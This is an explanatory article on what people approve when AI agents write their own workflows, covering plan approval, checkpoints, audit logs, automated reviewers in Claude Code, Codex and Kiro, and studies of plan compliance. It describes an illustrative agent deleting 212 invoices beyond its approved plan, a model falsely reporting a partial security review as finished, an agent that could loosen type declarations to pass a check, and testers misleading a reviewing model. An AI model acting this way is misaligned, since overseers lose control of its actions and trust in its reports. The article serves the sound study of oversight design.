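# What a human overseer approves when an agent generates its own workflow

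## Agents that write their own workflows, and what a person can be asked to approve

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, choosing each step itself. If asked why last night's backup failed, it might open a log file, run a command, and use the output to decide what to do next. Many agents also write a plan for the whole task before they start and change it when something unexpected turns up. The people responsible for the work usually approve some part of it, such as the plan, a risky command, or the finished product. What the agent does can differ from what they approved, even when the software works as intended and nobody has been careless.

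### Model, harness and tools

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it emits a tool call, which is a request to run a command, edit a file, send a message or use another service. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffolding, runs the call, returns the result, keeps track of the task's state and asks a person for permission when its settings require it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to add a feature to a large program, run the tests and submit the change for review. The harness orders the steps, validates the outputs and handles failures, and engineers can improve all of this without changing the model.

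An agent can also start subagents, each of which does one part of the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request for an agent's services. By that definition, an agent that delegates work is a user of its subagents. The person at the top may never see the requests that pass between them.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a single system with four parts: the model, the harness (the software around the model), the environment, and the person or institution that delegates authority. The division is useful here because the approval prompt belongs to the harness. If a model proposes to delete a folder, whether anyone learns of it beforehand depends on how somebody configured the harness.

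### Workflows that a programmer fixes and workflows that an agent writes

*Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, Anthropic, 2024) reserves the word "workflow" for systems in which code that a programmer wrote in advance determines which model call or tool comes next, and uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Other writers use "workflow" for both. In that wider sense, a self-written workflow is a plan, script or graph of subtasks that the agent produces for the task at hand and may revise during the run.

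In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) sort such systems by whether their structure is set before deployment, just before a particular run, or during one. They distinguish static from dynamic workflows by whether the branching was written in advance. A rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" leaves a workflow static, because its author foresaw the failure and wrote the response into the template. A workflow is dynamic if the decision to add a new checking step or start a new agent is made only once the failure is known.

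They also distinguish the reusable template, the structure a given run used (the "realized graph"), and the execution trace, which is the run's sequence of states, actions, observations and costs. Someone approving a fixed workflow can, at least in principle, read every branch it could take, while someone approving a plan the agent wrote reads a draft of the realized graph, which the agent may change. Yue and colleagues grant that fixed workflows are easier to inspect and constrain. But fixed workflows break when the data or tools differ from what their author assumed, and this is the main reason for letting agents write their own.

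### The invoice migration

Suppose a company is replacing its accounting software, and an accounts manager asks an agent to move the supplier invoices from the old system into the new one. The agent shows a plan with three steps: export the invoices, convert them to the new format, then import them and check the totals. The manager reads the plan, finds it sensible and approves it.

Midway through the conversion, the agent finds 212 invoices that seem to be in the old system twice. The new system rejects entries that match on supplier, date and amount, so the import would stop at the first pair. The agent adds a step to its plan and deletes the second entry in each pair from the old system before continuing. Most of the pairs are probably clerical errors, but a few may be separate invoices, for instance where a supplier delivered twice in one day and charged the same amount each time.

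It is debatable whether the manager's approval covered the deletion. One could argue that it did, because she approved the goal of a working migration and the deletion served that goal. One could also argue that she approved only three steps, none of which removes anything from the old system. In a technical sense, the company had already allowed the deletion if it gave the agent a login with the right to delete.

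The technical sense is the easiest to set aside, because a login with delete rights gives an agent permission to delete but doesn't settle how independently it may do so. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from independence in carrying it out. At one of its levels, an agent may take a consequential action only after a human approves or equivalent outside confirmation arrives. At the next level up, the agent may act alone within set limits.

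Here, the manager seems to have approved the three steps rather than the goal, though not every departure from a plan needs new approval. Nobody would complain if the agent reran an export that had timed out. The deletion is different because it changes the records the manager would go back to if the migration failed, and because nobody asked her what counts as a duplicate, which is an accounting judgement. Going beyond what the user asked for is usually called overreach. The boundary would be less clear if the agent had left the old system alone and only skipped the second copies on import. Sensible managers could disagree about whether they had agreed to that. A plan with a branch in it ("where two invoices match, import one and list the other") would have settled the matter in advance, but writing it would have required someone to anticipate duplicates.

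The supplier who delivered twice and now has one bill on file is also affected. Zhu and Cai distinguish affected people from the party that delegates authority, because those affected bear consequences without having authorized anything. No form of approval by the manager gives the supplier a say.

### What a yes can be about

The manager could have given her yes at several other moments, and to other things. The table sets them out for the invoice case.

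| What the person approves | What the person knows | What remains open | What the person can still undo |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Goal: "move the invoices" | The purpose, and perhaps which systems the agent may use | Every step, and what counts as finished | Everything, since nothing has happened |
| Plan: export, convert, import | The intended steps and their order | What the data contain, the exact commands, any later revision | Everything, unless the agent changed something while it prepared the plan |
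| Workflow script | The loops, the branches and the order of calls | What the data contain, and what each subagent does within its part | Everything, up to the start of the run |
| Standing rule: "ask before deleting" | A class of actions | Which actions will fall into the class, and in what circumstances | The rule, for future actions only |
| Single action: delete these 212 records | The command, and the work so far | The command's full effects, and the rest of the run | The pending action, by refusing it; earlier ones only if a way back exists |
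| State at a checkpoint: conversion done, import waiting | Results so far and the problems that came to light | The remaining steps | The remaining steps, and earlier ones if someone kept the old state |
| Finished result: the new ledger | The outcome, as far as anyone inspects it | Whether to accept, correct or reject it | Whatever backups and reversals allow |
| Audit log, some time afterwards | The recorded actions and approvals | What to repair, whom to tell, what to change next time | Often less still, because other work now rests on the result |

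Further down the table, the approver tends to know more but can undo less, so waiting for more information means losing options. Standing rules do not fit this pattern well. A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a class of actions, and it still applies long after the person has stopped thinking about it. "Ask before deleting" would have required approval before the 212 invoices were deleted, even if no one had foreseen duplicates. "Allow all changes to invoice records", written to stop a stream of prompts, would have let the agent delete them.

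A workflow script is more exact than a prose plan, but harder to read for anyone who does not program, which may well include an accounts manager. Some products already show users such scripts. In Claude Code, for example, the model writes scripts called "dynamic workflows" to run many subagents, as Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains. Such a script does not specify exactly what each subagent will do. If one line starts a subagent with the instruction "clean up the records for this supplier", the approver knows when and how many times that will happen, but not what cleaning up will involve.

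Approving single actions is less precise than it sounds, because an action has no standard size. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, compare agents that work by mouse and keyboard with agents that issue commands. One command can do the work of many clicks and usually leaves a clearer record, but a mistake in it affects more. They add that a click can also be dangerous when it confirms something destructive. The agent could delete the duplicates through 212 separate confirmations or through one database command. The manager would face either a long series of nearly identical prompts or a single prompt whose effects she has to work out from a line of code.

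Some harnesses have a model review tool calls in place of a person. This automated reviewer allows each call, blocks it or escalates it to a person. The human approval is then the earlier decision to trust the reviewer.

### Plan approval, checkpoints and audit logs

In plan approval, a person accepts or rejects the agent's proposed work before it starts. Feng and colleagues describe two ways of doing this, using the example of an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. In the first, the user edits the plan directly, adding and deleting steps and assigning some to herself. In the second, she says what she wants changed and the agent rewrites the plan. For example, she wants no quantitative analysis until she has seen the research questions, so the agent drops that step. Changing course takes little effort at this stage, which is the main attraction of plan approval. But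 the plan rests on what the agent could find out beforehand. Chen and colleagues point out that relevant facts about a software environment may stay hidden until a tool call succeeds, and that permission prompts can appear after the agent has formed its plan. Approval alone also does not bind the agent to the plan. Unless the harness compares later tool calls with the plan, the approved text is only context for the model.

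A checkpoint is a point where a run stops, saves its state and waits for a person before it resumes. Schluntz and Zhang expect agents to pause at set points or when they meet an obstacle. A programmer or user chooses the set points, but the agent has to recognize for itself when an obstacle means it needs help. The agent in the invoice case met an obstacle and did not treat it as one. A checkpoint between conversion and import would have shown the manager the duplicates only after the agent had deleted them during the conversion. She would have needed a stop before the first change to the old system. Colleagues may also enter new invoices while the run is paused, so the list the manager approves may be out of date within an hour. More frequent stops also make approval fatigue more likely, meaning that a person checks requests less carefully as they pile up.

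An audit log is the stored record of what was proposed, approved and done, which someone reads during or after the run. It resembles the execution trace of Yue and colleagues, which holds a state, an action, an observation and a cost for each step, but it also records who authorized the action and what that person saw on the screen. Without those entries, a reader can establish that the agent deleted 212 invoices and still be unable to tell whether the manager agreed to it. Zhu and Cai call an outcome verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own narrative can confirm it, so a log that the harness writes is better evidence than the agent's closing summary. Someone who reads the log during the run may still be able to stop it, but Zhu and Cai warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective control, because the person has to notice the trouble in time and understand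 it.

### Older work on supervising automatic machines

These arrangements have a history in engineering psychology. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and introduced a ten-level scale of automation that later writers have often copied and adapted. At the fifth level, the computer carries out the action it has selected if the human approves, which is close to plan approval and action approval. At the seventh, it does the whole job and then has to tell the human what it did, which is close to an audit log.

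*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine experts, defines supervisory control as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists the human supervisor's tasks as planning, teaching the machine by giving it commands, monitoring it, discovering when it fails or finishes, intervening, and learning from experience. In an MIT laboratory system of the late 1970s, for example, the operator taught a remote arm to unscrew a nut from a bolt by pressing buttons to enter a string of commands. The operator saved the string as NUT-OFF and then ran it. Pulling the control stick returned the arm to manual control at once.

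An agent that writes its own workflow takes over the first two items on Sheridan's list. Instead of composing NUT-OFF, the person reads the agent's version and approves or rejects it, which takes a different skill. Sheridan and Hennessy held that supervisory systems can never be completely closed, because the human must be able to set subgoals, but here the agent set the subgoal "Remove the duplicates".

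Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with separate levels for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. Separate levels fit the invoice case better. A prompt just before the deletion would have given a person control over execution, while the analysis that selected the 212 invoices stayed fully automatic. A manager who could not check the matching would have been approving its output on trust.

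Some frameworks still rate autonomy on a single scale. Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to rate the risk of agents that organizations build for their own use. The agent contacts an approver only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor it. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. Zhu and Cai object to any single scale because it hides how much authority the agent has, how long it keeps that authority and how directly its actions affect the world. Their objection is especially strong for workflows that agents write themselves, because the user's role can change several times during one run.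 The manager was a consultant while she read the plan but at most an observer by the time of the deletion.

### Kinds of evidence

Whether approval works in practice is an empirical question, and three kinds of evidence bear on it. Product documentation can show what an approver sees on the screen and which settings remove the prompt, but little more. As Zhu and Cai observe, a product's availability shows that someone deployed an interface, not that the interface was reliable. Software tests, which run agents and harnesses on prepared tasks, can show whether an agent keeps to the plan it declared and whether the harness blocks what a person refused. Experiments with human participants can show whether people notice a bad step when they look at one, though the tasks are usually simpler and shorter than real work.

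Usage data from deployed agents show how often people approve requests, interrupt the agent or switch the prompts off. They don't show whether someone who approved quickly had read the request, though interviews can supply some of the missing reasons. Incident reports show that a particular failure can happen and sometimes explain how, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the runs that went well. Studies of log reading test whether people can reconstruct what went wrong from the record afterwards. The accounts manager would have to find 212 deletions among thousands of routine entries, and then the few that removed a real bill.

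## What current products show at the moment of approval

The accounts manager in the invoice example approved three lines of prose. Users of current products may approve other things, including a program the agent has just written. Whether they see an approval prompt often depends on a setting they chose weeks earlier or never changed. This section starts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because its documentation describes both the program and the prompt in detail.

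### The workflow prompt in Claude Code

Anthropic released dynamic workflows for Claude Code in late May 2026, according to its *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026). When a user asks for a workflow in plain words or types the keyword "ultracode", the model writes a JavaScript program, which separate software then runs in the background. The program can't read files or run commands itself. It starts subagents and collects their results, and its loops and conditions determine which subagent runs next. Without a workflow, the model would make that choice turn by turn.

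In the command-line version, the approval prompt lists the planned phases. The user can start the run, cancel it, or choose "View raw script" to read the program first. The desktop app shows a card with the workflow's name, its phases and a caution about token usage, with buttons for "Once", "Always" and "Deny". The phase titles are part of the script, so the user first sees the model's own description of the program. A title such as "Audit routes" doesn't show whether the phase will start four subagents or four hundred. Reading the script would narrow the range, but the documentation doesn't show how many users read it.

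Anthropic also documents a fourth answer on the Claude Code command line, "Yes, and don't ask again", which appears only when the user runs a saved, bundled or plugin workflow by name, not when the model has just written the script. In some permission modes, though, a plain yes has a broader effect, and in others the prompt never appears. The table combines the rules for workflow prompts with the mode descriptions in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

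| Permission mode | What runs without a prompt | When the user has to approve a workflow |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual | Reads | Every run, unless the user chose "don't ask again" for that named workflow |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Every run, with the same exception |
| Auto | Whatever the rules and an automated reviewer allow | First launch only, or never if the "ultracode" setting is on |
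| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Never |
| Non-interactive runs (started by a script or another application) | Whatever the rules or the developer's own code allow | Never; the same rules decide whether the workflow may start |

The row for auto mode matters most because, according to Anthropic's newer documentation, recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in that mode on every subscription plan. In auto mode, the first approval screen shows one workflow's plan, so a yes looks like approval of that plan alone, but Claude Code records any yes in the user's settings and starts later workflows without asking. Someone who approved a ten-agent documentation check in June would get no prompt before a 400-agent migration in November.

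Unlike the keyword, the "ultracode" setting makes the model plan a workflow for every substantial task in the session. One request can lead to three workflows in a row, one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. In auto mode, the user approves none of them beforehand.

### One yes and 615 tool calls

Anthropic's documentation includes a short script called "audit-routes", which looks for missing authentication checks in a web application (places where the code fails to verify who is making a request). The script first starts one subagent with the instruction "List every .ts file under src/routes/" and requires it to return the list in a fixed format. It then starts a separate subagent to audit each file on the list. Finally, it removes empty results and returns the rest.

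Suppose the first subagent finds 40 files. The run then uses 41 agents, and if each makes 15 tool calls (an assumed figure), the user's single approval has allowed 41 × 15 = 615 calls. None of these calls existed when the user approved the script. The 40 audit instructions didn't exist either, because the script builds each one by inserting a file name that the first subagent supplies. With *n* files and *c* calls per agent, the total is (*n* + 1) × *c*. At 15 calls per agent, the user would have approved the same script with the same phases whether the run made 135 calls for 8 files or 6,015 calls for 400.

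Claude Code stops any run at 1,000 agents to prevent runaway loops, which at 15 calls each would still allow 15,000 calls. It also shows a "Large workflow" warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens. The 41-agent audit would trigger this warning, but only after the first subagent had counted the files, and the warning doesn't pause the run. A separate size setting guides the model toward fewer than ten agents by default, but it is also advisory, and a request to check every file can override it.

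The 615 calls are still subject to some checks after launch, because the session's permission rules apply to each subagent's calls. In Manual mode, a subagent normally has to wait for the user's approval before running a shell command. But an audit consists mostly of reading files, and reads in the project folder need no prompt in any of these modes, so the launch prompt may well be the only one the user sees. For long runs, Anthropic suggests allowing the necessary tools in advance, which further reduces the number of later prompts.

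Suppose one of the 40 subagents finds a missing check and adds it to the code. It was told to audit, but nothing in the script prevents an edit. In Manual mode, the user would see a prompt before the change. In auto mode, Claude Code allows ordinary edits inside the project folder without review, on the grounds that developers can inspect them later through version control.

The last line of the script removes empty results, so if three audits fail, the returned list covers 37 files without mentioning the other three. The user can still find the failures by filtering agents by status in the progress view. A programmer reading the raw script could ask for a version that reports failures, but a user who saw only the phase list would have no reason to ask.

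### Why a program is harder to approve than a list

Each step in the manager's plan happens once and in a known order. A script with loops and branches describes many possible runs, and after the approval, the data determine which one happens. In the audit, the data determine only how many agents start. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes patterns that leave more undecided at approval. In "loop until done", the script keeps starting agents until some condition holds, such as a round producing no new findings. In "classify-and-act", one agent classifies the task, and its answer determines which agents the script starts next. To approve such a script properly, a person would have to consider every branch, including those that will never run.

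An overseer who knows when a loop will stop may still not know what the agent will do inside it. In one of Anthropic's example prompts, the user asks for a workflow that runs a type checker, a tool that looks for certain programming errors, and keeps fixing what it reports until the check passes or two rounds bring no progress. An agent could pass the check by repairing the code or by loosening the declarations the checker relies on. The loop would end successfully either way, though the user probably wanted only the repair.

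In one respect, however, a program is safer to approve. The software runs its loops as written, whereas an agent following a prose plan can skip a step or stop early. Anthropic gives the example of a model that handles 35 of the 50 items in a security review and reports the job as finished. It also warns that restrictions such as "don't do X" can get lost when the harness summarizes a long conversation. If a script starts one agent per file, the user can rely on the loop to reach every file on the list, but the list may be incomplete and the audits may be poor.

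A workflow accepts no user input during a run, so a user can't add a judgement halfway through. It pauses by itself only when a subagent prompts for permission or the user's account reaches a usage limit. The user can pause or stop it by hand, but Anthropic advises anyone who wants sign-off between stages to run each stage as its own workflow.

For the audit, the first workflow would return only the list of files. The user could add missing files, remove irrelevant ones and start a second workflow on the corrected list. If 40 files remained, the second approval would cover 40 agents rather than an unknown number, although the agents would not yet have made their calls. In auto mode, the model may start the second workflow without asking for approval, so the user should ask for the list alone and request the audit after reading it.

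Dividing the work into stages helps an overseer less when the job is very large. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used several workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. One workflow worked out how to translate the data structures, the next used hundreds of agents to write the files, and a further loop fixed errors until the tests ran cleanly. The translation produced about 750,000 lines in eleven days, or roughly 68,000 a day. Nobody can read that much code between stages, so a person approving the next stage would have to rely on summaries, samples or test results.

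### Plans that people can edit

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, writes its plan as a list of instructions in ordinary language. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (*Magentic-UI*, 2025) considered using a Python program instead, which would have given the agents more flexibility, but chose the list because it is easier for users to understand. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. For example, when a user asks for a table of recent papers on computer-using agents, the system proposes that a web agent find the papers and a coding agent put their titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links into a file.

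The user can edit these steps directly, describe a change in words or ask for a new plan. The agent starts work only when the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". Mozannar and colleagues hope that this will expose misunderstandings early and let users contribute what they know. For example, the agent may plan to search Amazon for a charger when the user knows that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one. Mozannar and colleagues contrast editable plans with the clarifying questions that OpenAI's Deep Research asks before it starts. Those questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the charger request was clear, and the user had to see the plan to object to the agent's method.

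After the user accepts a plan in Magentic-UI, a lead agent called the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is finished and whether the plan still works. If it decides the plan has to change, the system returns to planning and asks the user to approve the new version. In the invoice case, the manager might then have seen "delete duplicate invoices" as a new step before any invoices were deleted. But if the Orchestrator had treated the deletion as part of the "convert" step, the work would have continued under the old approval.

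A second safeguard could still have caught the deletion. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a separate model judges whether to ask. If the invoice agent had deleted records by clicking, that model would have decided whether to involve the manager. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in deciding when agents should ask for help. They wanted to interrupt users as little as possible but had no reliable signal for the right moment, so they settled on the instruction through informal testing.

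Claude Code also has a plan mode, separate from dynamic workflows. The model explores the project and writes a plan, and in most sessions the harness blocks edits until the user approves it. The user can edit the plan in a text editor or send the model back to keep planning. Approving the plan also sets the permission mode for the work that follows. One approval option starts auto mode, and another keeps manual approval of edits. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, the first option turns off nearly all further prompts. A user may study the plan carefully but give little thought to the permission mode, which determines who will check the actions.

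The keyboard controls make it easier to approve a plan by mistake. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, and pressing it during planning leaves plan mode, but once the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan. Anthropic's documentation tells users who want to leave without approving to press Escape first.

### How an automated reviewer replaces the person

Individual actions also need approval after the plan. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier makes many of these decisions. Anthropic launched the mode in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users accepted nearly all manual prompts anyway, and that the company wanted to offer something safer than turning the prompts off.

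When the agent proposes a tool call, the harness first applies the user's rules, which may allow the call, forbid it or require the user's approval. In auto mode, the harness suspends some broad permissions, such as a rule allowing every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. It then allows read-only actions and edits in the project folder, with a few exceptions for sensitive files. Most of the remaining calls, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier.

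Anthropic's classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick answer without explanation and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material and can still allow the action. Most calls therefore need only the first pass. The second removes most of the false alarms but also lets a few more dangerous actions through.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions from a web page. These exclusions sometimes leave it without relevant facts. For example, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent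 found the name in a list or made it up. This describes checks that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the checking, and Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict.

The instruction a subagent receives from another agent looks like a request from a user, so the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the person asked for. It then checks the subagent's actions as they come up and reviews the work again at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the subagent's report gets a warning, but nothing is undone. For dynamic workflows, Claude Code also marks the instructions in the script as computed text, so the classifier doesn't treat them as the user's own words.

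When an action is blocked, the agent usually receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, without consulting the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can also clear some blocks by specifically authorizing the action. For example, "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) has no effect unless the user names the branch. Users can block actions by stating a restriction such as "don't push", but the restriction can be lost if the harness later condenses the conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action.

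If the invoice agent had run in auto mode, the classifier would probably have stopped the deletion, because one of its default rules covers deleting existing resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The agent might then have skipped the second copies during the import, still without asking the manager. Auto mode also encourages the model to carry on without asking clarifying questions. The classifier is meant to prevent dangerous actions, not to get the manager's accounting judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

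OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature built around a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the process as of May 2026. The agent works freely inside the sandbox but must request approval to cross its boundary. A separate reviewing agent approves or denies each request. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn, end the turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

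OpenAI's reviewer gets more context than Anthropic's classifier. It can see relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing information. It could therefore find out where "job abc123" came from, but misleading text in a tool result could also reach it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that the reviewer never sees harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

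In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three questions. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had recently released a new version of Auto-review, so some of these details may have changed.

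Amazon introduced a third version in its coding tool Kiro on 10 November 2026. Giri and Raina (2026) explain in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that the user's rules again come first and a model reviews any action they don't cover. The model can run the action, block it or, if the case is uncertain, refer it to the user without a series of denials first. Kiro also goes back to asking the user, and shows the reason, after three steps in a row with a blocked action. The feature is off by default.

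During a one-week internal trial, about 30% of Kiro's actions went to the reviewing model, which passed about 2% of those to the user. At that rate, the user would get about 60 questions per 10,000 actions, compared with three in OpenAI's illustration. The figures show how much the choice of boundary and the reviewer's option to be unsure can affect how often the agent asks a person, but they can't be used to compare the reviewers' judgement because the two companies' tasks and boundaries differ. The user's answer can also apply to later actions. When Kiro asks about a command that would display stored cloud credentials, for example, the user can allow it once or create a rule that allows it in future.

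### Changes since October 2026

The same kind of agent-written program can run without a launch prompt when developers build their own agents on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a new configuration, dated 1 October 2026, that turns dynamic workflows on by default. Permission policies apply to the tools the subagents use but not to the start of the run. A developer can instruct the agent to describe its phases and wait for approval, but according to the documentation, nothing enforces this instruction. The developer can also cap spending in advance, and runs pause when they reach the cap.

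Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code records several changes that make approval more meaningful. Since 14 October, a workflow that moves with its session into the background has to go through approval again before it resumes. Since 30 October, users can't approve a blocked action from the list of recent blocks unless they can read all of it, even if the only problem is that the terminal window is too short. In early November, Anthropic added a notice for cases where the automated check returns no answer on a subagent's action, which previously didn't appear in the main view.

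Other changes leave the person with fewer decisions. A setting from 6 November makes Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise wait for approval, so the run continues without that action or the user's input. On 9 November, Anthropic changed how Claude Code treats "mods", extensions that can alter its behavior and that the model can write itself. In auto and bypass modes, Claude Code now turns on mods written by the model without asking the user. A mod's own tool calls also raise no permission prompt, even if the user has written a rule such as "ask before deleting", but rules that forbid an action, such as "never delete", still apply.

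## Tests of whether agents follow the plans they declare

An approved prose plan is often only context for the model, so it limits a run only if the agent follows it or brings any revisions back to the approver. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how closely agents follow plans, but they define following a plan differently.

### A score for plan compliance

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair reported bugs in real software projects. The standard plan has four phases: navigation (finding the relevant code), reproduction (writing a test that triggers the bug), patch (editing the code) and validation (testing the edit). A program assigned each of the agents' actions to a phase. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

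The score, which they call plan compliance, combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order compliance looks at when each phase first occurs. It is the largest number of phases that come in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It drops below 1 when the agent does something outside the plan.

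Plan compliance is the geometric mean of phase compliance, order compliance and phase fidelity, so a high value on one can't fully make up for a low value on another.

In one short run, the agent read code for three steps, edited a file in the fourth and submitted the result. It covered two of the plan's four phases, so its phase compliance is 2/4. Those two came in the right order, so its order compliance is also 2/4. It did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 4/4. The score is the geometric mean of the three, about 0.63, and the patch failed. In another failed run, the agent went through all four phases but started reproduction before navigation. Its order compliance is 3/4, and if it did nothing outside the plan, its score is about 0.91.

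The formula ignores how serious an added step is and how often the agent repeats it. An agent that exported, converted and imported invoices as planned, but also deleted 212 of them, would score (1 × 1 × 3/4)^(1/3), which is again 0.91. It would get the same score if its one added step were a harmless backup.

*One Step at a Time* (2026) uses a looser test, counting a run as adherent if the agent called at least half the tools expected from a written procedure. This low threshold avoids penalizing correct runs of branching procedures, where no single run needs every tool. But an agent could skip the one check the approver cared about and still pass.

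### Plans that developers wrote

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small in the same harness, SWE-agent. All four models were well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The eight settings included the standard plan, no plan, plans with a phase removed, added or moved, and a reminder of the plan every five steps. The plans came from the developers' instructions in the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's request, and no user had approved them. The runs therefore show how well an agent follows a plan it is given, but are only indirect evidence of how well it would keep to a plan that it proposed and a person accepted.

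Under the standard plan, Devstral-small followed the phases in order but often added steps, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, especially on easier bugs. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added steps but frequently skipped or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder benchmark, though that comparison covered only 31 tasks.

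The altered plans most closely resemble what a person does when editing a plan before approving it. When the plan moved reproduction to after the patch, Devstral-small still did it before patching. When the plan left reproduction out, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did it less consistently than with no plan, but some runs still included it. An agent may therefore perform a step that the user deleted from a prose plan, particularly if the model learned that step as a habit in training.

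### Plans that agents declared

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to plan approval, because their agents wrote the plans themselves. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). Each model first chose whether to organize the work as a fixed list, a list it would revise as it went, a tree of subgoals or several competing plans, and then wrote a plan in that form.

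The study compared three conditions. In one, the agent worked without a declared plan. In another, it received its own plan as text and then chose its actions freely. In the third, separate software matched to the type of plan controlled the order of work. For agents that had the plan only as text, a rule-based checker tested whether every checkable step matched an action in the declared order. A run failed if one of these steps was missing, but it could pass with any number of extra actions between steps, including an unapproved deletion.

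Even so, the agents kept the declared structure in only 22–27% of runs on the household tasks, 28–45% on Mind2Web and 12–25% on software repair. On WebArena, they kept it in 42–68% of runs. The abstract gives 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on software repair.

Agents followed longer plans much less often. On the household tasks, they fully followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is unavoidable, since an agent with an independent 80% chance of following each step would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. The observed drop was steeper. These agents were less likely to carry out a long, detailed plan in full, even though such a plan may look more reassuring to an approver.

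### Revision and unannounced departure

An agent can depart from its plan by writing a new one or by doing something else without revising it. Oota and colleagues account for this difference in a second measure, an adherence score from 0 to 3 that a language model assigns after reading the plan and the record of the run. A 3 means the agent completed nearly all the important steps and the record shows it. A 2 means it omitted or only partly completed at least one meaningful step, a 1 means it followed only a small part of the plan, and a 0 means it did not meaningfully follow the plan. If the agent explicitly revises the rest of its plan, the grader must judge the run against the new version. Extra actions don't lower the score unless they replace a planned step or prevent its completion.

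This is a reasonable way to measure whether an agent does what it currently intends, but a poor way to measure whether it does what someone approved. An agent could drop everything the user agreed to, write a new plan, follow it closely and earn a 3. A related count in the same study has a similar weakness. On the household tasks, agents that could revise their plan completed 100% of their planned steps, while agents with a fixed plan completed 86–93%. The 100% figure is much less impressive if the agents could change the list of steps along the way.

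If an agent writes down its revised plan, the harness can at least send the revision back to the user, as Magentic-UI does when its lead agent decides that the plan has to change. In all of these tests, the agents revised their plans without asking anyone.

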